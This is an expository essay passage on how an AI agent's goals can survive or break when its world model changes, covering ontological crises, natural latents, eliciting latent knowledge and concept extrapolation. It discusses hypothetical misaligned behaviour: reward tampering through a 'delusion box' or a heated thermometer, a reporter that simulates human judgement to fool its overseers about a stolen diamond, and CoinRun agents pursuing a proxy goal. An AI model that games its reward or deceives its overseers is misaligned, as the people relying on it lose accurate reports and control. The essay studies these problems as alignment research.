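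Zahavy also says that language models are "structurally incapable" of the inventive step, but his argument doesn't establish this. He examines a single historical case and doesn't identify any function that a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can't compute. If language models can't invent axioms, the reason is more likely to be how people train and use them. He cites the orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues later got much better physics from a transformer by changing the setup.

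### Can a simulated world supply the missing idea?

As a remedy, Zahavy suggests world models that an AI can act on. A video generator may show an apple falling only because apples usually fall in its training videos. In an interactive simulation, an AI could try things no video shows, such as cutting an elevator's cable, and observe what happens. Zahavy thinks this could replace the bodily experience Einstein drew on.

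Bodily experience can't have given Einstein the whole idea, though. Light crosses an elevator 3 metres wide in about 10 billionths of a second. If the elevator accelerates upwards at the rate objects fall on Earth, the light appears to drop by ½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² metres, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres. That is roughly a third of the width of a proton, so nobody could have felt or seen it. Einstein extended the familiar experience of falling to cases that no one had experienced.

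A simulation has a related problem. A simulator that follows Newton's laws would show light bending in the accelerating elevator, because the floor moves while the light crosses. Whether it also shows light bending in an elevator standing on earth depends on the law of gravity that the programmers wrote or the simulator learned from its training data. Experiments in the simulation could therefore help an AI notice that falling objects behave alike in the two elevators, but the AI couldn't learn from them whether real light does too.

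For that, the AI would have to propose the general principle itself and test it against the real world, as astronomers did by measuring starlight near the sun. A simulation might still make such a proposal more likely, just as the count list helps children notice a pattern in the numbers. Thought experiments helped Einstein, but it is an open question whether an AI would need a simulated world for such experiments or could carry them out in words and equations.

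### New proofs and new definitions

Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, because mathematicians don't study the material world. AI systems have also had some of their clearest successes in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and other systems reached gold in 2025. By January 2026, Zahavy could also cite Aristotle, a system that had produced verified solutions to open research questions.

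In all these examples, people had already stated the problem in existing terms, and the AI solved it. The systems often work with a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against precise definitions. AlphaProof also generates variations on a difficult problem and trains on them, but as Zahavy notes, the axioms stay the same. These results show that AI can find new proofs, but not that it has introduced new mathematical concepts.

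Answering a question posed in existing terms can require a new concept. Mathematicians had been asking for centuries whether the solutions of polynomial equations could be written using only arithmetic and roots. Around 1830, Évariste Galois worked out for which equations this is possible by studying groups of ways to rearrange an equation's solutions. Other mathematicians later found more uses for groups, which are now a basic concept in mathematics and physics.

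To find out whether an AI has done something similar, mathematicians would have to search its proofs for definitions that nobody had used before. Lean can confirm that a proof containing such a definition is correct, but not whether the definition is useful elsewhere. Most new definitions in a proof are abbreviations that a reader could replace with the original terms. They would count as the third grade of novelty, like the routines that DreamCoder adds to its library, only if they made other proofs easier to find.

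## What happens to an agent's goals when its world model changes?

An AI that replaced today's physics with a better theory would have to work out what its goals meant in the new theory. Researchers often describe a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each state of the world a number according to how much the agent wants it. The states come from the agent's ontology, the set of entities and states its world model uses. If the agent adopts a new ontology, its utility function has no values for the new states.

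Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent replaces the world model in which its goals are defined. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a particular temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move, so its utility function does too. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't basic or even clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. A thermometer in the region would read the same as before, but the utility function takes an input that the new model doesn't provide.

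The agent could keep its old ontology, but that would limit what it could predict and do. Its designers could instead write a new utility function, though they would need to understand the new ontology first. That may be difficult if the agent learned it from experience, since learned variables can be unfamiliar, like those a network found in videos of a pendulum.

### From four positions to five

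De Blanc proposes a way to translate the goal automatically and tests it on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utilities for the four positions are (0, 0, 0, 1). It then discovers that the corridor has five positions, so it needs five utilities instead of four.

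The method looks for a function φ that translates new positions into old ones. For each new position, φ gives a probability for each old one. The utility of the new position is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on how the two models work, and not on how anyone has labelled their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them state for state, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should nearly do so. He also looks for a function in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. Together, the two functions should let each model simulate the other:

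1. Start from a position in the five-position model and use φ to translate it into the four-position model.
2. Predict the result of an action, such as moving right, in the four-position model.
3. Translate the result back with φ⁻¹.
4. Compare it with what the five-position model predicts directly.

The same procedure should work in the opposite direction, and the models should agree about what the agent will see. De Blanc measures any mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

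D(P‖Q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here, *p* is the probability that a model gives an outcome directly, and *q* is the probability that the outcome gets by way of the other model. The divergence is zero if the two always agree. If a model is certain of an outcome that gets a probability of only 0.5 by way of the other model, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. The method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make this total as small as possible:

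Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

The matrices T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ contain the old and new models' predictions for each action *x*, and A₀ and A₁ contain their predictions of what the agent sees. De Blanc's printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ where this one has A₀φ, and it differs similarly in the last term. The printed version must be a mistake, because A₀ turns positions into sensor readings, and φ⁻¹ can translate only positions. His explanation of the method also implies A₀φ.

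His program started from random values and adjusted them step by step to reduce the total. Different runs could end at different solutions, so the table shows φ from the best of ten.

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the two corridors match, and the new middle position is split almost equally between the old second and third. The original goal gives a utility of 1 only to the old fourth position, so its translation is the bottom row, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

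A goal of standing at the third position, (0, 0, 1, 0), is harder to translate. It becomes (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so the agent should go to the fourth position, and the third is only about half as good. The method has in effect treated "third" as "one step from the right end". But the old third position was also two steps from the left end, which describes the new third position. If the designers had chosen it because there was a charging socket two steps from the left end, the agent would now wait in the wrong place. The old goal doesn't determine which description matters, because both fit the same position in a corridor of four.

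The translation can also change how an agent weighs risks. Suppose each step to the right adds one point of utility, so the old utilities are (0, 1, 2, 3). The new ones are about (0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3), so the two middle steps add half as much as the outer ones. In the old corridor, the agent was indifferent between the third position and a coin toss between the second and fourth. In the new one, it prefers a coin toss between the third and fifth positions, worth about 2.25 on average, to being at the fourth for certain, worth 2.

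De Blanc says that the agent can nearly recover its starting information by translating from one model to the other and back. This is true from any of the four old positions, since the agent returns to the same one with a probability of at least 85%. But from the middle of the new corridor, the probability is only 27.6% by his own figures. The old model also simulates the new one poorly there. Moving right from the middle takes the agent to the fourth position, but the old model, with translation in both directions, gives that outcome a probability of about 36% and the right end about 50%.

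De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says he wants to open the question rather than settle it. The method applies only to models with a finite number of states and would take far too much computation for large ones. Both models must also have the same sensors, actions and time steps. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) formally defines linear translations between ontologies, but an agent can't use that definition alone to determine which of several translations its designers would want. Other proposed ways to fill that gap are to find concepts that different world models must share (natural latents), extend a goal's concepts to unfamiliar cases (concept extrapolation), or have the agent learn its goal.

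### Goals about what the agent senses

An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal concerns only its own inputs. The best-known example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. At each step, it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper limit on a formal measure of intelligence, but neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

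AIXI can replace a theory of atoms with a theory of quantum fields without losing its goal, because pursuing that goal requires only a prediction of future rewards, which either theory can supply. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a general class of utility functions, but these still depend on the agent's history of actions and inputs. Some of the ontology does stay fixed, since standard AIXI assumes a classical environment with an objective history, as *Quantum AIXI* (2025) points out.

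De Blanc objects that designers care about what an agent does to its environment, and that a reward is only a proxy for this. An agent rewarded whenever a thermometer reads 20 °C could warm the thermometer and leave the room cold. Its goal would survive any change in its model of physics, but that goal isn't quite what its designers wanted.

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) describes a more general version of this problem, due to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its real inputs with any others it likes. Suppose the agent can get a reward of 1 at every step by using the box, and an average of 0.8 without it. If it thinks the box exists with probability *P*, using the box is worth at least *P*, while ignoring it is worth at most 0.8*P* + (1 − *P*). At *P* = 0.9, these come to 0.9 and 0.82, so the agent uses the box,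 as it does whenever *P* is above about 0.83. The agent can become more certain that the box exists by exploring. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments aren't complete proofs.

### Goals about a learned model

Hibbard proposes that an agent should first infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from that model. He compares this to how he thinks about his dogs. When he can't see or hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, so he judges that they are reasonably happy. He wouldn't want a delusion that stopped him from knowing how they really were.

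In his first example, the environment has three yes/no variables. At each step, the second variable takes the first's old value, and the third takes the second's. The first becomes "yes" if exactly one of the other two was "yes" before the step, and "no" otherwise, except that 1% of the time it takes the opposite value. The agent sees the first and third variables, unless it chooses to overwrite its own readings. It scores a point when its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed", which is the second.

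Overwriting the readings doesn't help the agent, because it doesn't change the hidden variable. If the agent keeps watching, it always knows the hidden variable's value, which is the value the first variable had one step earlier. If it blinds itself for 100 steps, the chance that no random reversal has occurred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The agent therefore has a reason to leave its sensors alone. Hibbard says that his examples don't prove this for a broad class of agents, and that in an environment with no randomness, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to look.

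However, a goal of this kind brings back the problem that AIXI avoids. Designers write the utility function without knowing what the agent's model will contain, so they can only describe what the agent should look for in it. In Hibbard's example, the description "the environment variable that is not observed" fits exactly one variable. If the agent later adopted a model with two hidden variables, the description would fit both, and the agent would have no way to choose between them. In a model with no hidden variables, it would fit nothing.

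Hibbard accepts that such an agent may fail, or may have to keep searching for something that fits. He expects that designers of complex agents will know enough about the physical world to write flexible descriptions, which could include text and pictures. His example is a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. This approach seems reasonable for John Smith, whom an agent can identify from an address and some photographs, but it's less reassuring if the goal depends on physics that the designers don't yet know.

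Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, raise a similar worry about agents that should complete a task while changing little else. Such an agent uses its world model to estimate its impact, so its idea of "low impact" may drift away from people's as the model changes. They also think it would have an incentive to alter its model so that its actions seemed to have little effect. Hibbard's agent avoids this self-deception by judging plans with its present model, but this rule doesn't specify how it should judge plans after it adopts a better model.

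### The diamond maximiser

Even a goal that is simpler than human values may not survive a change of ontology. *Diamond maximizer*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, considers an agent that wants only to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define, as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The article argues that the goal would still be difficult to identify in a universe that might follow any of many possible physical laws.

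Suppose the designers know chemistry but not nuclear physics, and their model treats carbon as a single basic kind of atom. The agent then discovers that atoms have nuclei made of protons and neutrons. Every carbon nucleus has six protons, but the number of neutrons varies: 98.93% of carbon atoms are carbon-12, which has six neutrons, and 1.07% are carbon-13, which has seven (physics.info).

Carbon-12 and carbon-13 form the same chemical bonds, so most people would count both as carbon. But an agent could decide that "carbon" had meant only carbon-12 all along. It would then count a carbon-12 atom as diamond only if its four neighbours were carbon-12 too. If the two kinds are mixed at random, 0.9893⁵, or about 95%, of the atoms in an ordinary diamond would qualify. An agent that wanted as much diamond as possible would have a reason to throw away all its carbon-13.

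The agent has a worse problem if it learns that atoms aren't basic. Its utility function counts basic carbon atoms, and the new model contains none, so the function might return zero for every state the new physics allows. The agent would then have no reason to prefer one action to another, unless it still assigned some probability to the old physics.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the old physics is right. Plan A would make a billion diamonds if the new physics is right and none if the old physics is right. Plan B would make one diamond if the old physics is right and none otherwise. The agent's utility function gives plan A an expected value of zero and plan B an expected value of 0.000001, so the agent chooses plan B. Its behaviour depends entirely on a theory that it is almost certain is false.

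### A robot, a prankster and the human case

An agent may also stop working. Wei Dai's essay *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a hypothetical robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model contains everyday objects, simple physics and basic psychology, and its utility function refers to these. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function no longer receives the list of objects it needs, so it returns an error and the robot crashes.

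Dai thinks people are in a similar position. Our everyday models treat oneself, other people and "dumb matter" as basic kinds of thing, and our goals refer to them. We think of pain as a property of a person, but a physicist's description of particles and their velocities includes no such property. A selfish person only has to treat the object marked "self" differently from everything else, whereas an AI whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

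Unlike the robot, people don't crash when they learn physics. According to Dai, they keep their everyday models and goals and use formulas from physics only for particular problems. An engineer can calculate the load on a bridge without deciding which patterns of particles count as people. Dai considers this clever because it lets them use new physics without defining pain or the self in physical terms.

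But Dai doubts this could keep working if people had many copies of themselves running on different kinds of hardware, or merged into groups with no clear boundaries. Someone who wanted what was best for herself would then need to know which copies counted as her, and the everyday concept of a self doesn't cover that case.

### Goals that survive and goals that lose their object

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives a more optimistic account. It suggests that everything people value exists only in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs. We can therefore keep our values when our beliefs about the lower levels change radically. As a commenter on Dai's essay put it, learning that apples consist of atoms doesn't make them any harder to eat.

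Another commenter gave a reason to think that our goals already apply to the physical world. One process turns the world into a person's picture of it, and a second turns that picture into a value judgement. Together, they assign a value to a physical state without anyone having to define an apple in terms of particles.

That works when the person's picture of the situation is accurate. If someone mistakes a wax apple for a real one, the combined process values it as a real apple. It would also give a high value to a world where everyone was deceived into thinking their friends were happy, which is the delusion box problem again. And it gives no answer when a person has no settled picture of the situation, as with Dai's copies.

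The account in *Embedded Agency* fits de Blanc's temperature example well. Physicists still use temperature in quantum theory, and a heating engineer's goals didn't change when physicists adopted that theory. But *Embedded Agency* notes in a footnote that its argument doesn't cover radical changes at the high level. The Florentine experimenters' "degree of heat" was a high-level concept, and no later theory has a single quantity that corresponds to it.

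Suppose an agent with the Florentines' concept wants to store as much "degree of heat" as possible. It can have one litre of water that is 80 degrees warmer than its surroundings, or 100 litres that are 5 degrees warmer. Once the agent separates temperature from heat, it finds that the single litre has the higher temperature, but the 100 litres store more heat (500 units, compared with 80). Its old goal doesn't determine which it should choose. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, criticizes writers on the subject for typically choosing examples where the right answer seems fairly obvious. In this example the right answer isn't obvious, even though the physics is simple.

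Some goals turn out to refer to nothing. After Lavoisier, an agent that wanted to collect phlogiston would have nothing to collect, whereas a chemist who wanted to make "dephlogisticated air" could still get much of what he wanted, because the phrase often referred to oxygen. A third commenter on Dai's essay argued that things that turn out not to be real are much harder to deal with than things that turn out not to be basic. That seems right, since a theory of atoms can explain what an apple is, but no theory can help an agent find phlogiston.

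The usual human example is loss of faith. *Ontological crisis*, an entry on the website LessWrong, says that believers who lose their faith may find their goals obsolete or even nonsensical, and have to rebuild their preferences. Naiff and Goel add that private blasphemy goes from being a very serious act to having little effect. Dai replies that this is a mild crisis at most, because a world of people and matter is much the same whether or not it also contains gods.

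However, the size of a change in someone's ontology is a poor guide to its effect on their goals. A commenter on the essay imagined people who care about God's displeasure above everything else. If they stop believing in God, they lose only one item from their world model, but they now act entirely on concerns that used to be secondary. The same change of belief would make little difference to someone who cared only a little about God's wishes.

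Dai also thinks some crises may have no solution. Many people dislike arbitrary moral choices, so they would accept only a principled way of translating their goals. Evolution put our everyday models together piecemeal, so there may be no principled way to translate goals from them. Dai thinks feelings of nihilism might then be justified, but leaves the question open.

People can sometimes translate an old goal into new concepts by asking what they wanted the old thing for. Someone who learns to separate heat from temperature can work out that baking bread requires a high temperature and that keeping a house warm all night requires a lot of stored heat. Her other goals settle a choice that the old concept leaves open. An agent that wants only to maximise "degree of heat" has no other goals it can use to choose between them.

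## Can a goal be carried over to a new world model?

An AI that helps someone has to work out what her goals mean in its own world model, which may divide up the world differently from hers. This raises the same difficulty as a change of ontology, even if neither model changes.

John Wentworth described the difficulty in a 2020 essay, *The Pointers Problem*. Statisticians call a variable latent if a model infers its value instead of observing it. Trees, other people and their happiness are latent variables for us, because our eyes receive only light. Wentworth argues that people's goals mostly concern latent variables in their own models. For example, a woman may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be happy, even though she will never find out whether he is.

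An AI can't learn a person's goals just by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In Wentworth's example, one of these worlds contains a genocide in a distant country. If the pictures don't show the genocide, she ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. If they include news photographs of mass graves, she ranks that world low, and the AI may conclude that she wants genocides to stay out of the news.

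The AI also has to choose between her world model and its own. If it uses hers, it will predict badly wherever her model is wrong. If it uses its own, the variables that her goals refer to may not exist there. Wentworth asks which variables in the AI's model, if any, correspond to hers, and what "correspond" means. Sometimes none do, for instance if she wants ghosts to be happy. He is more hopeful about trees, because even an alien with a radically different world model could notice that examining one tree reveals something about the others.

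### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this hope into a theorem. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent, Λ, is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could calculate hers. Her latent has to meet two conditions:

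- Mediation: once you know Λ, learning about X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from either part alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is approximately one for two well-separated chunks of gas in the same container. You can work out the temperature from either chunk, and once you know it, measuring the motions of the molecules in one chunk gives you almost no information about those in the other.

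An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, defines a weaker version of redundancy for cases with many parts. If you leave out any one part, the rest must still give about the same information about Λ. A thousand tosses of a coin satisfy this, since any 999 give almost the same estimate of the coin's bias, but a single toss doesn't reveal it.

Bob's latent only has to meet the mediation condition for the theorem to guarantee that it determines Alice's. If Bob's latent accounts for everything that connects X₁ and X₂, it must contain any information found in both parts. That includes Alice's latent, because she can work it out from either part.

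Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once you know X₁, learning it again tells you nothing new about X₂. He could also use X₂. Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in both cases, so she must be able to work it out from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

### Two kinds of coin

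Real cases meet these conditions only approximately, so the theorem comes with an error bound. It measures uncertainty by entropy, in bits. Let ε_red be the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after looking at one part, and let ε_med be the information that the two parts still share once you know Bob's latent. Bob's latent then leaves at most this much uncertainty about Alice's:

ε_med + 2ε_red

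Suppose a factory makes two kinds of coin in equal numbers. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Alice tosses one of these coins in two batches. Her latent is the coin's kind, so she starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. It meets the mediation condition exactly, because the tosses are independent once she knows the kind. How closely it meets the redundancy condition depends on batch size. If each batch is a single toss, seeing one batch leaves her 90% sure of the kind, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. In the table, Bob's latent is assumed to meet the mediation condition exactly.

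| Tosses in each batch | Uncertainty after seeing one batch | Most that Bob's latent can leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 11 | 0.0015 bits | 0.003 bits |

The guarantee is almost worthless for single tosses, but with batches of 11, Alice can be confident that Bob's model contains her distinction between the two kinds, however he describes the tosses.

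Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the coin's bias could be any number from 0 to 1 and each batch has 1,000 tosses. The bias serves as Bob's latent, and Alice's latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, so the bias determines it to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins, for which the two batches can easily have different majorities.

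No batch can determine the bias itself exactly. However large the batches are, a second one adds about half a bit of information about the bias to what the first gave. Strictly speaking, then, a bias that could be any number never meets the 2025 version of redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell still call the bias of a die an approximate natural latent, which is reasonable in practice because half a bit is a small share of what a batch reveals, and that share shrinks as batches grow. A batch of 1,000 coin tosses reveals about 4.4 bits about the coin's bias, and a batch of a million reveals about 9.4 bits.

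### Where the conditions fail

Often no natural latent exists. *Natural Latents: The Math* gives the example of two single tosses of a coin of unknown bias, which provide too little data to identify the bias.

It also shows that the exact number of heads isn't a natural latent, although it looks very similar to the bias. If you know that 10 tosses gave 6 heads, and the first 9 gave 5, the last toss must have been heads, so the tosses aren't independent once you know the total. You also can't work out the total from nine tosses alone.

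A reader of the post worried that requiring redundancy would exclude statistical facts, such as an average difference between women and men, because nobody could learn that difference from meeting one woman and one man. Comparing two large groups should solve this, just as larger batches do for coins. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping anyway, because their error bound gets worse as the number of parts increases.

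A more serious limitation is that Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the two parts. An agent usually adopts a new theory because it predicts some things better than the old one. As Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, a scientist can rely on the theorem only where the old theory's predictions were correct. The new theory must also explain how those parts of the world are connected.

The theorem also doesn't cover some of Wentworth's concerns from 2020, such as that a smiling face may hide misery. If someone's unhappiness leaves no trace in her face, voice or behaviour, an observer can't recover it from two separate parts of what he sees. It might still be a natural latent over different regions of her brain, but the guarantee would only help an agent that models those regions.

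Even where the guarantee holds, it doesn't tell anyone how to find the translation, which could be extremely complicated.

### A translator and a simulator

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, had studied how training might find a translation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the one whose forecast people would like best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

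The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't forecast the misleading video. So Christiano and colleagues want to train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal variables to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply the right answers only for cases they understand. Two very different reporters would get all of these right:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts and answers from those.
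- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that answer.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Still there | Still there |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and covers the camera clumsily | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | Gone | Still there |

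Only the first three cases can be in the training data, so both reporters have the same loss. If the labelers make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it copies the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues look for another feature that training could penalise. One candidate is complexity, but the translator may be simpler than the simulator only while the predictor is small. A simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, which stays the same size as the predictor grows. A translator needs only the link between each human concept and the predictor's variables, but these links can grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, a translator needs many steps to get from the fields to the number of people in a room.

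They are more hopeful about penalising computing time, because a translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. The penalty would help only if the training questions were hard enough to slow a simulator down. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for example in response to changes in the predictor's state. A simulator could defeat this by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the video.

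People could also try to adopt the predictor's model themselves and use it to label the difficult cases. But in the worst case, the best model contains nothing like "diamond" or "robber", so it isn't clear how people could use it to label anything except the video. Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch. They think it is more likely to come from messy models than from a revolution in physics. The variables in such models are neither more detailed nor more general versions of ours, and may have no short explanation.

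Natural latents would help with only part of this problem. If "the diamond is in the vault" is a natural latent, a direct translator must exist for any predictor whose variables meet the mediation condition, but training could still produce the simulator instead.

### Extending a goal in several ways

Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when an agent moves to a new model in which an old concept or goal is no longer well defined. A goal splinters if it can be restated in several natural ways using the new model's features, and these restatements give different results in some cases. Armstrong's approach doesn't look for a single correct translation of the goal.

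One of his examples uses smooth red cubes that don't glow and furry blue eggs that do. Suppose a robot's goal is to collect red objects, and its old model contains only colour. Its new model also contains texture, shape and glow. Every rule in the table gives 1 point to each ordinary red cube and 0 to each ordinary blue egg, so comparing scores on these objects can't determine which rule is right.

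| Rule | Ordinary red cube | Red, furry, dark cube | Blue, smooth, dark cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if smooth | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of red, smooth, cube and dark | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

A robot that had learned the last rule would make no mistakes with familiar objects, but it would value a blue cube twice as much as anything its designers wanted it to collect.

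Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for the task of carrying a concept into new situations. The agent works out several restatements of its goal and can act where they agree. If they disagree, it asks a person or acts cautiously, for instance by choosing the option whose lowest score across the restatements is highest. Choosing this way, the robot would keep collecting ordinary red cubes, because they score 1 under every restatement, while each unfamiliar cube scores 0 under at least one.

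This approach doesn't require a final theory of the world or of morality, because the agent only has to get from its present model to the next one. But the agent must consider the right restatements and ignore silly ones, such as "red, except for this particular object". Armstrong limits the list to simple restatements but doesn't settle what counts as simple. The definition of simplicity is an inductive bias, and the agent's behaviour could depend heavily on it.

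Asking people what they want also works only if they have an answer. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people haven't described in enough detail from preferences that are themselves undefined. The agent can settle the first kind by asking more questions. But if people's own concept has splintered, they need to decide what they want before they can tell the agent.

Christiano and colleagues suggest a way to avoid some of these decisions. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, it may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry. A person could instead ask for a strawberry picked from a plant that grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on, back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The person's old concept of a strawberry covers the fruit of every plant in this chain.

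### What happened when the coin moved

Experimental evidence suggests that training can leave a goal ambiguous. CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level, gets past obstacles and receives a reward for reaching a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents ran to the right end anyway.

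The goals "get the coin" and "go to the right end" earned the same reward in training, just as "red" and "smooth" scored the same for familiar objects. Training therefore didn't determine which goal an agent would pursue. Levels with the coin elsewhere would have distinguished the two.

This wasn't an ontological crisis, because the agents never replaced their world model. Their weights and their way of processing the screen stayed the same when the researchers moved the coin, and only the levels changed. The agents may never have had the goal of getting the coin. They may not even have represented reaching the right end of the level as a goal, since a habit of moving right would produce the same behaviour.

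No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have followed a learned goal through a change of representation. The studies of grokking followed networks as they built new representations, but those networks were doing arithmetic and weren't pursuing goals in an environment. A proper test would have at least three stages:

1. Find the representation that an agent uses for its goal, and confirm by intervention that changing it changes what the agent pursues.
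2. Train the agent to predict new kinds of events until that representation breaks up or disappears.
3. Give the agent choices on which different restatements of the old goal disagree.

Training in the middle stage couldn't include rewards for the goal, because they would teach the agent a new version of it. But without such rewards, the agent might forget the goal, which would be hard to distinguish from a crisis.

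### Concepts that the new model dissolves

For now, we can compare the approaches only by their assumptions and by what they would do in imagined cases. The table includes the map de Blanc used to translate a goal from one corridor to another.

| Approach | What the two models must share | If the new model dissolves the concept |
|---|---|---|
| De Blanc's map | The same actions, sensors and time steps, and similar behaviour | Returns the closest match, however poor |
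| Natural latents | The same predictions about at least two parts of the world | Gives no guarantee |
| Direct translator | Variables from which each human concept can be calculated | Has nothing to translate, so training may favour a simulator |
| Concept extrapolation | Enough familiar cases to compare different restatements | Asks a person or acts cautiously |

*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up to Wentworth's essay, uses depression as a test case. Suppose people want to eliminate depression, but it is really several conditions that reinforce one another. An AI models each condition and has no variable for depression as a whole.

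Whether depression is a natural latent depends on how its symptoms are related. If a single underlying state causes both poor sleep and low mood, and each reliably indicates that state, any model that fully explains the correlation must contain it. But if poor sleep also causes low mood directly, the two remain correlated even among people with the same level of depression. Depression then fails the mediation condition, and the AI's model needn't contain anything that corresponds to it.

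De Blanc's map would still return a translation in that case. The objection in the follow-up essay is that there may be no good translation, and the method should then fail gracefully instead of settling for the best available one. This criticism is fair because an agent that determinedly pursues a poor match could do more harm than one that stops and asks.

The essay proposes that an AI should use whichever models people believe track the things they care about. Someone might trust a psychiatrist who won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression more than she trusts herself, even if she couldn't follow the theory. The test is whether she believes the AI's estimates track the truth. If designers instead rewarded the AI for agreeing with her own estimates, it would learn to fool her, like the human simulator. The proposal avoids having to translate every concept, but it depends on people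 judging well which models to trust.

The Florentine "degree of heat" is a harder test because either of two later concepts, temperature and total heat, could replace it. If you divide a bath of warm water in two, you can measure the temperature from either half, but to work out the total heat from one half you also need to know the size of the other. Temperature is therefore a good candidate for a natural latent over the two halves, while total heat isn't. An agent that had used "degree of heat" only for thermometer readings could expect to keep its goal, but the theorem doesn't support that expectation if the agent had also used the term for the amount of heat.

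Concept extrapolation would keep both restatements, but caution doesn't settle the choice between them. Suppose the agent from the previous section, which could store either 1 litre or 100 litres of warm water, gets a third option:

| Water | Degrees above surroundings | Units of heat | Lower score, raw numbers | Lower score, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0.16 |
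| 20 litres | 20 | 400 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 100 litres | 5 | 500 | 5 | 0.06 |

The cautious choice is one litre if the agent compares the raw numbers, but 20 litres if it first divides each number by the best available. Degrees and units of heat have no common scale, so someone has to decide how to compare them before the agent can choose cautiously.

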